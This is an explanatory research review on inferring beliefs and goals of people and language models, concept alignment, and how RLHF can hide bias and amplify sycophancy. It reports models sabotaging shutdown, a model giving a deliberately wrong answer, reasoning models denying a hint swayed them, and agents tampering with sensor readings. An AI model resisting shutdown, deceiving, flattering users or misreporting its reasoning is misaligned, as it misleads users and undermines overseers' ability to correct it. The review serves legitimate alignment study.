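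Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar walks, in which the agent knew all about the restaurants. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. This suggests that the model's interpretations of behaviour are much like people's. The study could not show that these interpretations were correct, because the agents were drawings on a map with no true preferences to check against.

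Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not apply to the model because its list of possible planners excludes agents that seek the worst outcome. The model therefore has the normative assumptions they said were necessary, but it can only detect failings included in the list. Other methods also infer the person's construal, which is the simplified model of a task that the person uses to plan.

### Recovering one goal from two sets of beliefs

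AI developers often try to learn what people want by showing them two short clips of a system's behaviour and asking which is better. The clips stop before the task is finished, so the answers depend partly on what people expect to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a way to remove the effect of those expectations.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step, to the left edge of a grid. Clip B shows it taking two steps, which make better progress if the left edge is a dead end. A person who thinks it is a dead end will prefer B. But they will prefer A if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A method that counts only the penalties within each clip predicts that everyone will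 choose A. A method that assumes people know how the grid works will treat a choice of A as a sign that they like the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where *r* is the reward for what happens in the clip, and *V* is what the person expects to follow from its final state. The person is more likely to choose the clip with the higher score. The learning program fits *r* and *V* together, then passes on only *r* as the person's goal. If the person has a false belief about the left edge, it ends up in *V*.

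The data can separate *V* from *r* because *V* counts once, at the end of a clip, while *r* adds up throughout it. If two clips end in the same state, *V* cancels, and any remaining preference must come from *r*. It also matters that some clips start in different states, because if they all started in the same one, the *h* terms in the formula for equivalent rewards could cancel again.

The method comes with a proof that any *r* and *V* that fit all of a person's choices will give the right goal, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can express what the person wants in the long run, and that they prefer one clip to the other exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. It also assumes that they imagine the clip's effects eventually fading. That excludes anyone who thinks that one clip ends in a permanent loss and the other does not,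 as many people would if one clip showed the only copy of a database being deleted.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different states, the program needed about 15,000 choices to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs whose clips ended in the same state made learning faster.

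The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, but real people may not. The simulated people also had false beliefs only about what happened after the clip ended. If a clip ends when the database is deleted, the mistaken and misaligned systems each have an expected loss of 5 in *V*, so the method cannot distinguish them. The clip would have to continue until a program failed, when the losses of 100 and 25 would appear in *r*. Like the access logs, the longer clip would have to show whether the database was in use.

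### Do language models have beliefs to measure?

The methods so far assume that the agent has beliefs and goals, but a language model may not have any. It might give unrelated answers to questions that ought to depend on the same belief, in which case there would be no belief to infer.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to many prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts per case, using three to ask how likely something was and the other 13 to ask for a decision.

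Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt was an instruction to act if the probability was above 20%. In another, missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would win 4 points or lose 1. An agent that maximises expected value should make the same choice in all three.

The researchers inferred the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions had an AUC above 0.90, meaning that they correctly ranked a random pair of cases, one in which the model acted and one in which it did not, more than 90% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, which also stayed accurate for wordings and settings that the researchers had not used to fit the statistical model.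 For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Weaker models were less coherent. They often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief but do not consistently convert them into numbers or actions.

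This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had a degree of belief about each case. It is much weaker evidence about their goals, because the prompts supplied them. Only one of the 13 decisions left the model to weigh the two kinds of error for itself. As with the tennis players, the researchers could infer the models' beliefs because they already knew the payoffs.

The experiment also raises the question of whether a belief belongs to a model or only to a model in a particular conversation. In a further test, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's training therefore accounts for only part of its belief about a case, and the rest can differ from one conversation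 to the next.

### When beliefs do not lead to actions

A system can have a correct belief and a suitable goal and still do the wrong thing. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step it saw the whole grid as text and chose one of four directions.

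The researchers trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action the model took, both calculated from these estimates. A gap of zero means that the model took the best action given its estimated beliefs and values.

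Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On states absent from the probes' training data, the probes identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, which suggests that reasoning did not help by giving the model a clearer idea of where it was. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

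Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough. A probe shows what somebody can decode from a network, which may not be what the network uses. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers fitted the values separately for each condition, so part of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit rather than a more consistent agent. Still, the collisions show the risk of judging from actions alone, since an observer might have inferred that the agent had a false belief about the wall, or even wanted to hit it.

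### Estimating a model's goals

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to measure goals while allowing for this kind of failure. They had language models play three games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's, such as sharing a limited resource. They modeled each player's preferences with weights on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. A separate set of numbers describes how well the player pursues those preferences. These numbers account for looking only one step ahead, discounting later results, repeating the previous action, and occasionally making choices unrelated to the preferences.

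The researchers also gave the language models 15 standard tests from economics and psychology that are supposed to measure the same preferences. The results did not consistently predict how they played. Preferences and habits estimated from one game did better, helping to predict choices in the other two. When a language model was told to play a character with particular priorities, its choices broadly reflected them, but the weight given to each priority varied with the game and the language model.

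So there is something stable to measure, and asking about each preference separately can miss it. But the method requires an assumption about how the other player will behave, which could lead researchers to mistake a belief for a goal. As Abels and colleagues note, cooperation can come from concern for the other player, hope of a later favour, or a mistaken belief about what the other player will do. If a language model wrongly expected its partner to repay every kindness, the estimate could show a concern for others that the model did not have.

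### Role-play, instructions and other explanations

Some researchers doubt that current methods can support claims about what a model believes or wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) approach the question through deception, which involves both beliefs and goals because a deceiver tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack them.

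Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which someone who knows any two can often predict the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, mate, fight or escape, and can then infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody has a similar list for language models. Because a model's beliefs and goals are both unknown, Smith and colleagues call attributing them "very underdetermined".

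A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They interpret this as a change in what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answers were honest mistakes. But when prompts from a popular honesty test gave Gemini a fictional role, such as a secret agent, it almost always returned to its real identity after one request to stop role-playing. Gemini makes false statements in both situations, and an observer who compared them with what it says elsewhere could label both as lies.

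In a third case, a user asks a model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and says that the right answer will help to make a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, as if to deceive the user, but frequently went on to explain that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying both to refuse and to follow the instruction to give one letter, though it may also have meant to deceive and been bad at it.

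Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find similar problems across research on deception, self-preservation and other humanlike failings in AI. One study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which seemed to suggest a desire to keep running. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives for finishing the task. A model that believed it was supposed to finish the task first would resist shutdown just as one that wanted to keep running would.

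Measured rates of misalignment are also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score a fixed set of answers from models that other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data. The share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge they used and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and style, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired a bad goal.

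Gupta and colleagues object to inferring a model's motive from its behaviour without testing other explanations, but they do not dismiss the original findings. A model that sabotages its own shutdown is a problem whatever its reasons. The doubts are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, because those came from short, well-defined decisions with known payoffs, while in the disputed cases both the belief and the goal are unknown. For these cases, Smith and colleagues recommend belief interventions, which put the model in closely related situations that change what it believes and measure whether its actions change too.

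## How mismatched concepts lead a machine to the wrong values

Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an AI system has to align its concepts with people's before it can align its values with theirs. People choose between options as they understand them, so a system that assumes a different understanding will misread their choices. For example, someone standing in a bicycle lane has probably not noticed the lane. A system that assumes the person knows where bicycles go could infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

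Their main example is Alice, who is going out for coffee. She much prefers a family bakery, which has good coffee and her favourite pastry, to a fast-food shop, where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a closed courtyard. Anyone can reach it through some unlocked buildings, but Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food shop. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings sees her ignore a bakery within easy reach and infers that she prefers fast food. An assistant that learned from this observer would keep sending her to the fast-food shop, even after she found the way through to the bakery.

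### Inferring the preference and the construal together

Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the observer's mistake in three steps:

1. List the rewards *R* that Alice might be pursuing, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each reward, work out how likely her behaviour ζ would be if she planned with the true map *T*, which specifies where every action leads.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each reward, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

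In symbols,

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) × P(R)

The joint version replaces the true map with Alice's construal, T̃, which is the simplified map she plans with. The observer doesn't know T̃ either, so it considers every combination of reward and construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

To find how likely Alice is to prefer the bakery, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which she does.

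Suppose the observer watches Alice on three mornings in three neighbourhoods. In two of them, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and she goes to the fast-food shop. In the third, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. The observer thinks that she has a 0.95 chance of choosing her favourite among the places she believes she can reach:

| Alice | Fast food, with the bakery in a courtyard | Bakery, on the street |
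|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the way through | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prefers fast food, knows the way through | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A standard observer uses only the two rows in which Alice knows the way. It gives the three trips a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery, and about 0.045 if she prefers fast food. If it starts with equal probabilities for the two preferences, it ends up assigning a 95% probability to fast food. A joint observer starts with equal probabilities for all four rows. The second row gives the trips a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, which is far higher than any other row gives them, so the joint observer ends up assigning a probability of about 90% to the bakery.

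The joint observer gets this right only if it sees the trip to the street bakery. If it saw only courtyards, it would give the bakery a probability of about one third, however many mornings it watched. Modelling construals makes it less confident in the wrong answer, but, as with the earlier results on identifiability, it still needs to see behaviour that the rival explanations predict differently.

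### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues adapt an existing result to limit how much an observer could lose by ignoring construals. They compare two policies on the real task, one learned with the construal and one learned without it. The difference in total reward is at most

β × R_max / (1 − β)² × m

where β is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward available in one step, and *m* is the mismatch between the two maps. To find *m*, take each action in each state, add up the differences between the probabilities that the two maps assign to its possible results, and keep the largest total.

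With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The largest possible total reward is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A mismatch of 0.1 is small, and could mean that a person thinks an action always works when it works 95% of the time.

Rane and colleagues describe the bound as tight, so a small mismatch can produce a large gap. But it is an upper bound, so the gap in a given task may be close to zero. The formula is even less informative for Alice, who thinks that walking up to an unlocked building will leave her outside, when in fact it will take her in. The two maps differ completely on that action, which makes the mismatch 2 and the bound 180. No gap could be that large, so the formula puts no limit on the error in her case.

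### The maze experiment

The researchers tested whether the error occurs in practice using three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Three-by-three blocks of blue squares stood in the way. Most of the squares were impassable, but a few lighter ones, called notches, let a walker through. Four simulated walkers crossed all three mazes. Two knew about the notches, and two treated every block as solid. In each pair, one preferred the pink goal and the other preferred the yellow goal.

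The standard and joint programs did equally well on the walkers who knew about the notches. The difficult case was the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so could reach the pink goal in only one maze. The standard program inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint program correctly inferred pink.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised they could walk through notches and whether the walker preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% of participants got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the standard program's. Each correlation is based on only four points, one per walker, so the difficult case can account for most of the difference.

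The instructions also helped participants by explaining that notches "can be hard to see", that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that each walker would always choose their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can allow for what somebody has failed to notice once they know it may matter, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The joint program had help too, since it only had to consider whether a walker used notches or ignored them. As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, a real street has countless features that a person might overlook, so a short, hand-written list of construals would not be enough.

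### Missing a fact or dividing the world differently

The word "concept" can obscure the difference between two kinds of mismatch. In the first, a person lacks only a fact. Alice understands buildings, doors and locks but doesn't know that one of the doors is open. If somebody tells her, she will walk through it to the bakery. In the second, a person divides up a subject in a way that no single fact would correct.

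*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child has no concept of volume, and so believes the tall glass holds more juice. The child and the adult might struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice even if both want to be fair. Similarly, followers of Aristotle and Newton could both talk about "motion" but be unable to discuss it productively, because Aristotle's physics is meant to explain changes of quality and Newton's is meant to explain how projectiles move.

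The maze experiment tests the first kind of mismatch. In its mathematics, the walker and the observer use the same squares and moves, and differ only about where some of the moves lead. Walkers who ignore the difference between light and dark squares could, like Alice, correct this after hearing one sentence, although one could argue that they divide up the maze more coarsely by treating a whole block as one object. The 2023 paper's examples from everyday life are also mostly about ignorance, such as people who don't claim government support because they don't know they qualify, and a surgeon who doesn't realise that a tool is still inside the patient.

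The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The joint program's model included every notch, and the program only had to allow for the possibility that the walker didn't know about them all. It never adopted the walker's construal. In such cases, it is enough to understand what someone doesn't know, which doesn't require sharing their concepts. As it stands, the formula for joint inference would not cover the child with the juice, because it uses the same set of states for T and T̃, and the child has no state for "the same volume in a different shape".

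### When a machine's model leaves out what people value

The mismatch is more serious when people's values depend on something that has no counterpart in the machine's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early account of this problem, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. Suppose programmers build an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its beliefs have improved, but its goal now refers to things that its model may not contain, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

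Designers could avoid such a crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want an agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with the readings instead.

The alternative that de Blanc proposes is to translate the goal. For each state *s* in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *o* in the old one. The utility of the new state is then

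U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

A second map translates in the other direction. A program searches for the pair of maps that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions about what the agent will sense and what its actions will do.

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent starts with a model of the corridor that has four positions, then gets a correct one with five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent still went to the right-hand end.

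Other goals would have been harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five positions and about 0.5 to the middle one. The programmer may or may not have wanted this, and we can't tell which from the structure of the two corridors. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

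### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers a similar difficulty between a person and an AI system that model the world differently. People mostly value things they infer and cannot directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy or only smiling. Statisticians call these latent variables. People also want these things to be real, and merely believing in them would not be enough.

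Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds where the news reports mass graves low, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reports them. The system could conclude that the person prefers mass killings to stay out of the news. To do better, it would have to learn how the person feels about the killings themselves, so it would need to find what in its own model corresponds to the person's concept of a killing. The pointers problem is to say what such a correspondence is and when one exists.

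Some human concepts may have no counterpart in the system's model of the world. If somebody wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, a system that uses the person's model will make bad predictions, but the system's own model contains no ghosts. Letting people rank the system's possible actions directly wouldn't be enough either, because they can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a medieval farmer's concepts.

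People probably cope well with losing a belief in ghosts if most of what they care about never depended on it. But someone whose whole idea of duty rests on pleasing their ancestors might be able to revise that idea in several ways, and might not want a machine to choose between them. It would be safer for the system to report that nothing in its model of the world matches the concept, and leave the revision to the person.

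Training an AI system on human writing only partly solves the problem. Such systems plainly use words like "tree", "happy" and "ghost" well, which makes the worst case, a machine with no counterpart for ordinary human concepts, look less likely than it did in 2011. But a system can understand exactly what a person wants and still pursue something else. Two speakers can also use the same word correctly in every case either has met, but apply it differently in a new one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit or the joined parts of a rabbit, and both translations fit everything the linguist sees.

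The essay offers hope for concepts like "tree". Trees form a repeating pattern, so studying one helps to predict others, and even an alien with a very different model could find that pattern useful. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea for two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. It proves that, under certain conditions, one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's, and that this holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met. But equal predictions are a strong assumption. People often want help from a machine because it predicts better than they do, and someone who expects to hear from ghosts will make different predictions from a machine that doesn't.

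*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple kind of translation, in which each feature of one model is a weighted sum of features of the other. For example, a person may think of a database as more or less "in use", while a system counts logins and automatic jobs separately. The system can translate its two counts into the person's concept by adding them. This kind of translation isn't possible for a concept like the happiness of a ghost, because no weighted sum of things the system can measure would give it.

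### Do human-like representations help a system learn values?

If concepts matter this much, systems that represent a subject as people do should learn people's values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a household robot that gets a penalty for stealing sweets. It should immediately become less willing to steal anything else, without needing a separate penalty for each kind of theft. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar.

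Their theory uses a standard method that predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In the simplest case, with two known actions scored y₁ and y₂, the prediction is

ŷ = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where *c* is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and *k* is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Suppose that stealing sweets and stealing a pen both score −1, and that the new action is stealing a bicycle. With a person's similarities of c = 0.6 and k = 0.5, the prediction is −0.8. A robot that puts *c* at 0.3 predicts −0.4, and so takes the theft much less seriously. A robot that instead puts *k* at 0.2 is off by the same 0.3, but it predicts −1.0, which is only half as far from the person's figure. A system's judgement of how new cases resemble old ones therefore matters more than its judgement of how the old cases resemble each other.

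Wynn and colleagues first ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they gradually corrupted an agent's similarity judgments. As alignment fell, the agent earned less and took more immoral actions, and below a certain level of alignment it did worse than an agent that ignored similarity. The setup nearly guaranteed this result, because the researchers calculated the uncorrupted judgments from the same moral scores that the agent had to learn.

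The researchers' experiment with human judgements is better evidence, because people rated similarity and morality separately. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They then got similarity scores for the actions from 16 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and four of OpenAI's GPT models. A simple learning agent used each set of scores to choose actions and received the human morality ratings as rewards. It practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

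Agents with more human-like similarities earned higher scores and took fewer immoral actions, both during practice and on the new actions. The pattern held for most of the ten qualities tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action would be, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. In a control where the agent had to learn the length of each description, human similarities were not the best, so they don't help with everything.

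These results support a link, but they don't show that human-like representations are necessary. Wynn and colleagues call them helpful but not sufficient. The language models also differed in many other ways, so the ones that matched people best may have been better models in general. All the actions came from one category of one ethics dataset, and all the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The scores were averaged across raters, so the agents learned a group's values rather than any one person's.

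Newer work looks at how a model represents the values themselves. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on others. The 49 training values and 66 test values all came from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions.

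The researchers then tried to predict these side effects before training. Comparing the written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing a model's internal activity as it acted for or against each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45, although the highest score such a method could have reached was about 0.89. A developer who writes a clear definition of empathy therefore knows little about what else will change when a model learns it. Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' representations with people's, so their study does not show whether more human-like representations would have fewer unwanted side effects.

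### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

People often correct this kind of mismatch by talking. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) proposes ways for people and AI systems to do the same. In its main example, someone asks for a science-camp poster that is "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester imagines bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are sensible readings. If the requester replies "make it less childish", the system may change the wrong thing.

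The framework groups possible repairs, or "moves", by what they change:

- **The situation:** supply missing information, such as "This will be viewed from across a school hallway."
- **The reasoning:** suggest another way to think about the task, such as treating the poster like a children's museum display and not a birthday invitation.
- **The interpretation itself:** add, remove or reweight a consideration, for example by putting readability ahead of novelty.

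Telling Alice about the unlocked buildings would be a move of the first kind. The child with the juice would probably need the second.

Subramonyam and colleagues apply the framework to an existing tool that writes quiz questions for teachers but sometimes failed to focus on what mattered in a text. They suggest the tool could list the features it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher could then delete that feature, describe what a pupil should be able to do after reading the text, and give more weight to causes and effects. The teacher and the tool don't need identical concepts, and can stop adjusting them once the remaining differences no longer affect the task. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) reaches a similar view from theory, arguing that AI systems should help people with different models of the world understand one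 another without making them agree.

Nobody has tested whether these moves work better than ordinary prompting. The quiz example is the researchers' reinterpretation of a reported problem, and they accept that mismatched concepts may not have caused it. They also warn that the list of features a system displays may not reflect how it works. This kind of repair depends on someone noticing that the result is wrong, which is easy with a poster and much harder with unreported killings.

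Their definition of conceptual misalignment also includes differences in what each side is trying to optimise and how much weight it gives each consideration, which this report calls differences in goals. If the requester wants a readable poster but the system was built to produce eye-catching ones, explaining what "appealing" means may fix this poster without changing what the system aims for in the next one.

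## Training a model to agree with people

Developers rarely explain to a language model what a word like "appealing" means. They show people two of its answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually begins with a second program, called a reward model, which learns to give each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(x, y) that predicts people's choices:

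P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, while keeping the model fairly close to the original.

Oktar and colleagues describe this as reducing divergence, because it brings the model's outputs closer to the judgements of the people who rate them. They worry that it may leave the model's representations misaligned and make the misalignment harder to find. Their argument also works for goals:

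1. People rate a model's outputs. They do not rate the representations or goals that produced them.
2. Different representations can produce the same outputs, and so can different goals, including the goal of getting high ratings.
3. A high rating therefore does not show which representation or goal lies behind an output.
4. Training penalises a model for expressing disagreement with people.
5. Disagreement is one of the main signs that a model represents a subject differently.
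6. Training can therefore remove the sign and leave the difference in place.

Oktar and colleagues compare this to the "spiral of silence" in political science, in which people keep unpopular views to themselves and so seem to agree with the majority.

Steps 1 and 4 describe how RLHF works, and the two networks that drew the same skull are an example of step 2. Step 6 is only a claim about what can happen. Training changes the connections that encode a model's representations, so it may change the representations too. If people rate a model on enough different tasks, representing things as people do may become the easiest way to satisfy them. Oktar and colleagues accept that good performance across varied tasks tends to go with representational alignment, although performance on a single task may not. The evidence in their 2023 draft is mixed. Training on human labels can improve a network's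 performance while making its representations less like people's, but networks trained on the same data often develop similar representations.

The published article concedes in a footnote that feedback could align a model with people on some dimensions, such as how useful its outputs are, and leave it misaligned on others, such as which things it associates with each other. The argument therefore shows that a model can get good ratings and still differ from people. Experiments are needed to find out how often training hides a real difference.

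### Hidden associations

The article's main evidence is about stereotypes. Oktar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave language models pairs of ambiguous stories about a crime with two suspects. The stories in each pair were identical except that the suspects' race and gender were swapped. The models consistently blamed the suspect from the stereotyped group, for example a Black man over a white woman. When asked why, they cited irrelevant details in the story. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a similar problem in later models that reason before answering. Some said they saw no hint in a question, even though the hint had influenced their answer.

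*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used over 33,000 prompts about 21 stereotypes to test eight models trained with human feedback. GPT-4 had looked unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, its answer correctly stated this 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave the models a shuffled list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels next to each. To calculate the score, they took the share of each of the two kinds of words that got the stereotyped label, added the two shares, and subtracted 1. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. In another, it gave five of seven arts and humanities subjects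 to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

The models had stereotyped associations on 19 of the 21 topics. They also made stereotyped decisions, although this bias was weaker. GPT-4 rejected the claim that women are bad at managing people, but tended to choose Ben for a workshop on management and Julia for one on weddings, when picking who would lead each. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same gap between stated views and associations in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

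A model can therefore pass a test of what it says about a group and still treat members of that group differently. To find out what training contributed, researchers also need to test the same model before training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after training meant to align it with human values. The training cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.13%. But the share of word associations that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random answers would have given 50%.

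Sun and colleagues found that training changed how a smaller Llama 3 model represented "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts. The original model represented both the colour and the race, while the trained version represented mainly the colour. They suggest that training taught the model to be careful about race, but that this has no effect when the model does not represent race. When they inserted internal activity from a prompt that was clearly about race, the bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

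This also casts some doubt on the test, because a model that reads "black" as a colour and pairs it with "terrible" may not be expressing a view about people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model made the stereotyped link only 38.5% of the time, below chance. The decisions in Bai and colleagues' study are better evidence of hidden bias, because they were about people with names.

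More recent models still have these associations, but some express them less when they reason first. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, which does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning also did not weaken associations with neutral words like "cause", which people mostly use about bad things. The models that improved may have learned to notice a stereotype and avoid expressing it, in which case the association could still be there.

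### Sycophancy

Feedback can also teach a model to agree with its users, even when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives each answer with probability

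π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the original model and β is how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose that the original model agrees with some false belief in 20% of its answers, and that the last factor is twice as large for answers that agree as for answers that correct the user. After training, the share that agree is 0.2 × 2 / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or about 33%. Doubling β squares the factor to 4 and raises the share to 50%. If the original model never agreed with the belief, it would not start to, however large β was.

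A reward model's preference for agreement comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Even if raters prefer agreement in most of these comparisons, the reward model may not learn to score it higher on average. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, but in the tenth it is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. The average score difference depends on the average log odds of the agreeing answer winning, which is slightly negative here, so the reward model would score corrections higher on average.

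Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

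Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because they share the mistake and think the answer is correct, or because they know the user is wrong but find agreement kinder. Better-informed raters would solve the problem only in the first case. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is certain to share any mistake in it.

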